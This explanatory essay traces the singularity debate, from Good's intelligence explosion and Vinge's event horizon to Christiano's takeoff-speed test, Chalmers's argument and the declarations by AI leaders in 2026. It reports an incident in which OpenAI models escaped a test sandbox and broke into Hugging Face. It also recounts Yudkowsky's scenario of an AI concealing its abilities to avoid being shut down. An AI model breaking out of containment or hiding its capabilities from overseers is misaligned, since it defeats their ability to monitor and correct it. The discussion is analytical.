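# Would the Technological Singularity Be Gradual or Sudden, and Would Anyone Choose It?

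## What is the singularity, and what could "gradual", "sudden" and "deliberate" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people cause changes to the world that are too fast and deep for anyone to foresee or direct. Most accounts involve two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform about as well as people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would be far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff.

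Writers have disagreed for decades about what "singularity" means. Newspapers took up the disagreement in 2026 because several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close. Whether the leaders are right depends a good deal on which meaning they have in mind.

### From a remark by von Neumann to a book with dates

The word first appears in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) about his friend of twenty-five years, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs, as people know them, could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit, so the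 metaphor would have come easily to both men. Ulam's recollection is a single sentence that doesn't date the conversation or mention thinking machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea of the singularity with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process that drives it is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next version. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent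 machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, popularised the name "singularity". In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. He developed the idea ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA sponsored. There he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines,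 and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which limits how fast most animals adapt, because humans can try things out in their heads. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would, he argued, leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals.

Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann, he noted, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Without superhuman intellect, Vinge wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If the singularity failed to happen, he expected that hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex chips. People would own some very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up.

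The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a general audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Arguing from long exponential trends, he expected human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and the singularity by about 2045. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, summarises the 2045 singularity as a merging of human and machine intelligence. In Good's account, by contrast, people build the machine and are then left behind. Kurzweil still holds to the idea of a merger, and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he describes putting language and purpose into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are".

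### Three claims that share a name

By 2007 the word "singularity" referred to several theories, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, tried to separate them. He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

Kurzweil's school is "accelerating change". Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, so one can forecast fairly precisely when AI will cross a given threshold.

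Vinge's idea of the singularity is called the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole. Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a future shaped by something cleverer would differ in kind. In the strong version, the future after such a mind appears is absolutely unpredictable. Anyone who could predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move would have to play chess at its level, and predicting anything a superhuman mind does would likewise require being as clever as it is.

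Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the "intelligence explosion" school. Its core claim is that a feedback loop begins once technology can improve the intelligence that produces technology. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

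The core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. The forecaster assumes that one can predict what superhuman minds will do, which the event-horizon school denies. He also assumes that minds running at the speed of transistors would improve technology no faster than human engineers did, which makes no sense if there is an intelligence explosion.

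Only the strong claim about an intelligence explosion implies a sudden change. Smooth exponential growth implies a change that people could see coming for years, though it may be very steep by the end. The event-horizon claim leaves the speed open, because a future can be unknowable whether it arrives in a week or in forty years.

Total unpredictability is also the hardest of the three to hold consistently. In an email debate that included Vinge and Yudkowsky, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over whether people could understand posthuman minds at all. Hal Finney began with the comparison that makes the claim appealing: if a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect, human analysis of posthumans is hopeless. Yet Vinge himself spent pages of his 1993 essay on what such minds might be like, and guessed, for example, that they would copy and merge parts of themselves. Even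 if nobody can see past the arrival of superintelligence, people will still be doing much of the work in the years before it, and one can reason about how they will do it.

### How fast, and by whose decision

A takeoff is gradual if it takes many years and sudden if it takes months or less. A two-year takeoff falls in between, so it is clearer to state its length than to call it either one. A breakout is the extreme case, a sudden jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability, too fast for society to respond. (A program getting out of its test environment is a security failure, which ordinary software can also cause, and is not what "breakout" means here.) Recursive self-improvement can be gradual too. If each round took three years because every new system needed new factories and long experiments, AI would still be improving itself, but the takeoff would last decades.

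Whether the transition is deliberate is a separate question from whether it is gradual or sudden. A transition is deliberate if identifiable people or institutions decide when it starts, how fast it goes or whether it halts. It is undirected if many people make their own choices and nobody decides on the whole. This can happen even though people build every AI system on purpose, because each product launch may be a separate decision.

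Speed and agency combine in four ways, and Vinge's essay supplies two of the examples.

One possibility is a gradual, undirected singularity. Vinge pointed to intelligence amplification, the steady improvement of networks, interfaces and tools that make their users more capable. He wrote that it was going on all the time, "in most cases not even recognized by its developers for what it is". For example, an office might adopt a better search tool, then an assistant, then an assistant that supervises other assistants. After twenty years, the people who work there might no longer understand what the office does, even though nobody ever chose that outcome.

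Vinge illustrates the sudden and undirected case with a laboratory where all the earlier models were inert and a new one, to everybody's surprise, is active. The researchers protest that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

A gradual and deliberate transition might begin with a treaty between the governments that control the largest computing centres. Under the treaty, each generation of AI could use at most twice the computing power of the one before, and nobody could start on the next until inspectors had approved the last. Superintelligence might then be thirty years away because people had chosen that timescale. This would be an example of pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development or pausing it altogether.

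The remaining combination is sudden and deliberate. For example, a head of government might learn that a national laboratory has a system able to improve itself, and order the staff to run it at full speed before a rival does the same. Good opened his paper with a plea to build such a machine soon and on purpose: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

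A real transition could easily pass from one of these to another, since people can decide to start something without being able to steer it. Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable if it was possible, but he insisted that "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche, because small things set off even the largest ones. He thought people have some freedom over the initial conditions, though they may not know which nudge is right.

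"Fast" can also describe either the growth of AI systems' capability or their diffusion, meaning their spread into actual use by people, firms and governments, and the two can happen at different speeds. A program that can do most of a lawyer's research may exist for ten years before courts, insurers and clients accept it. Working life could also change quickly after capability stopped growing, because firms would go on finding uses for existing models for a long time even if every laboratory stopped training new ones tomorrow.

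The evidence people cited in July 2026 shows how easily capability and diffusion get confused. Shivam uses a measure of capability from METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an AI system can complete at least half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, pointed to companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were now quietly rehiring, and took this as a sign that the systems are not good enough. He may be right, but the executives in the Wall Street Journal passage he quotes blame AI's costs as well as its limitations, and a very able system can still cost too much to use. Hiring figures mostly measure diffusion, which can be slow even when the laboratories are making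 fast progress.

### What it means for a transition to be "forced"

People who doubt that anyone will choose the singularity often say that it will be forced, and the word hides three different situations.

Competition can force a transition without anyone ordering it. Vinge thought the singularity inevitable for this reason. He argued that every advance in automation brings such compelling economic, military and even artistic advantages that passing a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Work would continue even if every government in the world feared the result. Thirty-three years later Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a very similar account from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI if that became necessary, and Gao wrote in the statement,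 as Shivam reports, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Both are claims about incentives, and they hold for as long as rivals cannot bind one another, a political condition that could change.

An authority such as a state can also force a laboratory to build faster, share what it has built, or stop. The authority has then made a decision but the companies that obey have not, so a transition may be both deliberate and forced.

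A transition can also be forced on people who never agreed to it, whether or not anyone chose it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of promoting a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. If that story is false, it makes a choice by a few companies look inevitable to everyone else. Consent is also separate from control. Even if two governments signed a very careful treaty on the pace of AI, several billion people would live with the consequences without having been asked.

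### The declarations of 2026

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast on July 25, 2026. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) quotes him adding that he had been waiting for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". He described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, and did not mean that machines had taken over their own development. A year earlier, in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", he had written of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he said was not the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously. His view of the singularity as a steep stretch of a smooth curve is closer to Kurzweil's than to Good's.

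Elon Musk, who runs the rival company SpaceXAI, had posted "We are in the Singularity" on July 22. According to *Musk and Altman*, a report on the Israeli news site Srugim, his reason was that AI is already superhuman in many fields. That claim is about AI's level of ability in individual fields and doesn't involve a feedback loop. Chess programs, for example, have been superhuman at chess since the 1990s.

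Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. In May he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", meaning that it was near but had not arrived, and called the current AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, a dress rehearsal. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) took up his phrase and defined the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". That definition is easy to meet, because a company whose engineers use its present model to build the next one somewhat faster could claim to have met it.

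Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, separated AGI from the singularity in another way. He said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

The most considered declaration came in October from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he said the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity "has now begun". He described a feedback loop in which better AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these make better AI possible. He illustrated it with an extreme scenario from Anthropic's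 economists in which US output rises from just under $31 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 percent growth a year for four years.

Clark's loop still has people in it. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that in May he put the chance that an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent, so he does not think it has happened already. When Clark says "begun", he means that AI has started to speed up science, and he still treats Good's explosion as a forecast. He was also speaking for a company with a great deal to gain. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, a Polish report on the lecture, noted that Anthropic was reportedly preparing a stock-market listing that might value it at up to two trillion dollars.

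Most of the experts who replied to Altman and Musk in July used the older, stricter meanings of "singularity". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his statement. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that is still to come, the self-improving loop can hardly be running now. Shivam also quotes Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who has long warned about uncontrollable AI: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

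Much of the argument was about an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days before Altman spoke. During a test of hacking skills, with safeguards deliberately reduced, its models had escaped their sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The author James Barrat took this as proof that AI had escaped human control. Riemer and Peter, both at the University of Sydney, saw it as a security failure. Srugim quotes them as saying that the models were exactly the same after the break-in as before. The models had not learned from it or improved themselves, which bears directly on Good's definition.

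Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was less certain. He told Business Insider that the singularity might be like the event horizon of a black hole, which someone falling in crosses without noticing anything. He granted that there were "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he thought AI still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. In a comparison The Week quotes, working with today's AI is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". If Bostrom is right about the horizon, the fact that life in 2026 feels normal is weak evidence for or against the singularity having begun.

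Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and went through the possible definitions. People have not merged with machines, and he thought they could still see some way ahead. By his count, current AI could do at most two of the ten things he had listed in a bet eighteen months earlier, and those were tests only of expert-level AGI, not of anything beyond it. He doubted that there would ever be "a single magic moment", and thought that if there were, it would not come this decade. On the loss-of-control definition, he said, "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that greed was the main reason nobody did. Clark disagrees with him about whether the singularity has begun, but in Bangkok he too judged that AI was still under human control, and he gave governments a few years to write the rules.

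## Why do some expect the change to be gradual?

Marcus is a sceptic about present-day AI, but many people who expect superintelligence fairly soon share his doubt that there will be "a single magic moment". They mostly argue from how other technologies have developed. Engineers have nearly always improved technologies in small steps, each step has supplied tools for the next, and a mediocre version of a machine usually comes before a good one. If AI follows the same pattern, it will pass through many intermediate stages before superintelligence, and people will be able to observe them.

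How long those stages would last is a separate matter. Several of the best-known gradualists expect growth far faster than anything in economic history.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In the most ambitious version of the argument, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so people would make a century of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, in 25 years. This calculation counts the first decade as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and the next five years as another 40. Continued to the end of the century, it gives roughly 20,000 years of progress.

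Kurzweil's explanation is a feedback loop. In his simplified model, the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of the computers in use. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially. Spending on computers has also risen exponentially, so the growth rate keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth. He compared the model with 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. The computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

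Even double exponential growth remains finite at any given date. Kurzweil therefore held that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the singularity would only look like a break to people used to slower change. His example was the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, when hardly anyone noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time and seemed to have come from nowhere.

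He did expect the last part of the curve to be extremely steep. Once scientists could think a million times faster, he wrote, an hour would bring a century of progress.

Critics have objected most to Kurzweil's choice of milestones. His 2005 book charts major turning points in biology and technology, with the gaps between them shrinking steadily towards the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum pointed out that the chart stopped about thirty years early. When he extended it to the previous month, it implied that world-changing inventions should be arriving about a week apart. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid" because both axes are logarithmic. He is right about the mathematics. A straight line on such a chart means only that the gap after each milestone is proportional to how long ago the milestone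 happened, so the gap approaches zero at whatever date is chosen as the present. This also makes the chart useless for dating a singularity, since a chart drawn the same way in 1900 would have put the singularity in 1900.

Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends were a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrarily chosen milestones. The selection could go wrong if, for example, a modern author lists the telephone and the computer as separate breakthroughs but puts tens of thousands of years of improvements to stone tools under a single heading.

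The computing figures are better evidence, since a machine's speed and price don't depend on anyone's idea of a milestone, but they come from only one industry. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* says that the book's many other graphs look cherry-picked and that plenty of technologies have not followed the law. For example, anyone who had extended the trend in crewed space travel from the 1969 moon landing would have expected large lunar bases long ago.

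Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. He estimates that a process that has reached what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve can grow by only about another factor of ten.

Kurzweil had conceded in 2001 that each individual technology follows an S-curve, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he claimed that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, as had happened four times in computing, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Those four transitions are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, but they don't guarantee that it will come on time. If it comes late, progress will slow down, so Modis's objection is a much stronger argument against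 the singularity itself than against gradual change.

### Growth modes and the rarity of jumps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued from economic history that the change would be gradual in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts his argument. Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. Mechanical gears helped people build steam engines, which made railways possible. After some decades the world was very different, but nobody could have named the day industrialisation happened.

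Hanson also describes economic history as a succession of growth modes, each with its own typical doubling time. The world economy took centuries to double under farming and takes about 25 years under industry. Growth was fairly steady within each mode but changed enormously between them. A new mode might shorten the doubling time just as drastically. A hundredfold reduction, for example, would make the economy double every three months. The growth modes therefore support a gradual transition only if the next change of mode is as drawn out as the Industrial Revolution, which took generations.

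AI Impacts, a small research group, tried to quantify the argument from history in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The group extended the past trend on some measure of a technology and expressed a new advance's jump above it as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed to be rare. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, although it hadn't finished looking. It excluded the trivial jump that occurs when a measure first rises above zero, as when the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one.

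The count is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers had to judge how to extend each trend, and five cases give a probability only if we know how many advances there were in total. The method also detects departures from a trend, regardless of how fast the trend is. If AI improved itself in a loop, with each step slightly quicker than the last, there might be no discontinuity, though AI Impacts grants that the change could still feel discontinuous to people living through it. The group responds that feedback loops are common and very rarely run far or fast enough to dominate everything else.

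AI Impacts then considered reasons why AGI might be an exception to the general rule. One is that software is easy to copy, so one AGI could quickly become a huge number of them. The group replied that this is true of almost any program and seldom causes a jump, because a slightly worse program is usually running on the same machines already, as when a new audio player mostly replaces an old one. This reply works only if the last system before AGI is nearly as good as AGI, which the two sides dispute, but it does show that copying would magnify a jump without creating one.

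The group was also unconvinced by the argument that intelligence depends on one simple insight, and that whoever finds it will get everything at once. It pointed out that people have found many simple things before, yet big jumps have been rare. Nor was it convinced that even the first crude AGI would be revolutionary. That would require a leap in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and the group knew of no general tendency for important inventions to cause such leaps. None of the arguments for a large jump convinced the group, but it considered the question open.

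### Christiano's test

Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, so his version of the argument lost much of its relevance as machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made a case for gradual change that applies to machine learning. He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That AGI would still be extraordinarily useful, he argued, so it would transform the economy before the better version arrived.

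Christiano made this view testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins, because otherwise any sudden doubling would pass the test by falling inside a longer period. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. A doubling time of *n* years corresponds to an annual growth rate of 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

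| Output doubles every | Growth per year | Output after ten years, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present) | about 3% | 1.3 |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 |

If world output grew by 8, 15, 25 and 40 percent in successive years and then doubled in the fifth, that path would pass, because output would already have more than doubled over the first four years. A path with growth of 3, 3, 5 and 15 percent before the doubling would fail because output would not have doubled over those four years.

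Growth would be astonishingly fast on either path. Clark's extreme scenario, presented in Bangkok, has the US economy growing about 9 percent a year and reaches only the eight-year row, while Christiano's "slow" takeoff passes through the four-year row and then speeds up. AI Impacts lists his test alongside the definitions in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definition. If a government needed five years to pass a law on AI, the whole transition might be over before the law took effect.

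In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is about the period before powerful AGI. He thinks weaker systems will already have changed the world radically by then. He suggested that AI that is merely very powerful might produce growth of 50 percent a year, and he expected the rise from there to 100 percent to take years. His "slow" takeoff therefore brings big changes sooner than the fast one does, because even mediocre AI affects the economy. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

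### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that people can usually find a smooth curve afterwards, once they know what to measure, but he denies that progress will look smooth beforehand on the measures people care about. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year it rises from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it rises from 66 to 200.

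He also has practical reasons to doubt that there would be any warning in economic output. Regulators can keep a useful but imperfect AI off the market for years, but an AI wouldn't need their approval to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky has said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. A clever enough AI might also hide its abilities. For example, an AI might have an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and need an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. If it expected people to shut it down once they understood how close it was, its best plan would be to appear harmless for a year.

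Output might not give a warning even if nobody hid or blocked anything. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. If the AI part began at 0.2 percent of output and grew tenfold every year while the rest grew by 3 percent, total output would grow by about 5 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 145 percent in the third. The economy would fail Christiano's test badly, although AI had grown at a steady rate throughout. The test measures when AI becomes a large part of the economy, so people who expect smooth technical progress could bet against it without contradicting themselves. So could people who think that AI will kill everyone before output ever doubles in a year.

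Yudkowsky's deeper disagreement is about the technology itself. He compares AI to the nuclear bomb, where a country either has a working one or doesn't. He also points to human evolution. Animals became brainier gradually over hundreds of millions of years, and most improvements brought slightly better memory or a few more instincts. The comparatively short step from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees to humans then led to language, mathematics, guns and spaceships. On this account, small changes to the brain led to an abrupt change in what the animal could do, and small changes to AI programs might have the same effect.

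AI Impacts has two answers to the example of human evolution. First, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it is far from clear that humans are vastly better at these than earlier hominids were. If something had been selecting for the ability to build spaceships all along, creatures with chimp-like brains might well have built bad ones. Second, human success may come less from individual cleverness than from language, which lets groups accumulate what their members learn.

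The first of these answers seems to me the stronger, and it favours Christiano.

AI companies select directly for abilities that customers will pay for, and they sell each imperfect version as soon as it is useful, whereas evolution had no market to reward a partial ability for language. However, Yudkowsky's points about regulation and concealment don't depend on the comparison with evolution, and they would apply even if the underlying progress were completely smooth.

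### Altman's smooth curve and DeepMind's series of changes

Altman argued for the gradual view in *The Gentle Singularity*, a widely read essay from June 2025. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that it had so far been much less weird than one might expect. In his example, people are amazed that a program can write a fine paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a novel. He compared technological progress to a climb that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

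The image is accurate for exponential growth, because an exponential curve has the same shape at every point and no generation lives at a special bend in it. But the essay also describes developments that would make growth depart from that curve. Altman wrote that if AI let researchers do ten years' work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different", and he said the same of robots that build more robots and the factories for them. He doesn't explain why growth should stay on the old curve once these developments begin.

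In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Altman's essay almost line by line. He thought the lack of weirdness so far proved very little, because the world becomes strange when superintelligence is built, not when it is close. Altman reassured readers that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did that in 1000 BCE too, so Altman was predicting little more than that people will be alive. He also couldn't see how Altman could expect unimaginable discoveries by 2035 and still assume that humans would carry on much as before with better tools.

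Mowshowitz also relays Hanson's objection to Altman's claim that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive. Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't then have risen two or three times as well. Mowshowitz put the question to an AI model, which answered that pay depends on bargaining and contracts and lags years behind a technical change. If that is right, wages are as poor an early warning as Yudkowsky thinks output is.

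Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more careful than Altman. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, they expect that AI may bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology, and they doubt that the change will come in a single step when AGI arrives. They start with effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the programs that run on it. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same hardware go about 3 times further. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

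Ten years at that rate would mean ten billion times as much effective compute. Investment can't plausibly keep growing 2.5-fold a year for that long, since spending would multiply almost ten thousand times. Genewein and colleagues therefore also work out what happens without investment growth. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. A job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". It would happen even if the best models never improved, because work that only a few companies can afford now would become cheap for almost everyone.

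Their definition of superintelligence also makes a long transition more likely. They require a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, which is a much higher bar than beating the best individual in each field. Takeoff lasts longer with a higher bar, even if AI improves at the same speed.

None of this commits them to gradual change. If each new ability needs exponentially more compute, they write, steady growth in compute will bring only slow progress, but if abilities grow in proportion to compute, progress will be exponential. AI that speeds up AI research might make progress faster than exponential until some bottleneck slowed it. They describe a race between the accelerating and slowing forces, and warn that in the early phase it is hard to measure which is growing faster. Smooth progress up to 2026 is therefore compatible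 with either a gradual transition or the early phase of an explosive one.

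## How could a sudden breakout happen?

People who think a breakout is possible believe that the feedback loop Good described could make the forces accelerating AI research far stronger than the forces slowing it. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that such a loop can exist. The disagreement is about whether each turn would be quicker than the last.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which has to be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

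1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that keeps people or machines from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers kept this definition narrow on purpose. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would only be that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

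He gave two main reasons to believe the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. He knew that most earlier predictions about AI had failed. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought there was a more than even chance of it arriving before 2100. Sixteen years of progress in machine learning have made this premise much easier to accept.

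The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Anyone who accepts that machine learning will produce AI, but denies that AI+ will follow, has to believe that human intelligence is at the limit of what is possible or of what people can build.

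The argument depends mostly on its third premise. If the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than the people who built it, it is also better at designing AI. It can therefore build a successor that is another 10 percent more intelligent, which can do the same. Fifty such steps would multiply intelligence by more than a hundred, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for AI++.

This works only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If it fails, the loop can continue forever while adding little intelligence. For example, if a 10 percent gain in one generation of machines led to a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting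 point.

Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He compared Alan Turing with an average human and argued that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average human designed nothing of importance. This is fairly weak evidence. Turing is a famous example because he succeeded, and many people about as clever designed nothing important either.

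Chalmers points out that an explosion could come from a single ability that amplifies itself, for instance if better programs were better at writing programs. The argument therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Other abilities might or might not rise as well. An explosion in programming might do a great deal for science and little for diplomacy, and it would be a breakout only if it came with abilities that give power over the world.

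The argument doesn't imply a sudden change either. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, so a thirty-year progression to superintelligence would satisfy the premises. He expected a faster one because AI+ would probably run on hardware much faster than the brain. But he treats growth in speed and growth in intelligence as independent, since either could increase without the other.

He thought that if anything stopped an explosion, it would most likely be a decision by people, or by the machines, not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

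### One round of the loop

Suppose a company has a model that can do all the work of its research staff, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies of it. The copies study the results of earlier training runs, think of changes to the training method, write the code and test it on small models. After six months they have found changes that halve the computing power a model needs for the same work. The company trains a successor with these changes, so the same chips can now run 20,000 copies, which start on the next improvement.

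*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in much the same way: better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. The paper notes that older technologies also fed back into their own development. Better chips, for example, ran better chip-design tools. But human engineers were still needed in every round, and their number couldn't double whenever the tools improved.

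The second round in the example would take three months if twice as many researchers worked twice as fast and the next improvement was no harder to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and the outcome depends on how far each falls short.

The successor might be cleverer than its predecessor as well as more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two gains. It defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Greater efficiency may not help much if the system lacks something essential. A model that considers only efficiency implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible. The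 20,000 copies are therefore useful only if each can do the whole job.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of the loop use some version of a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

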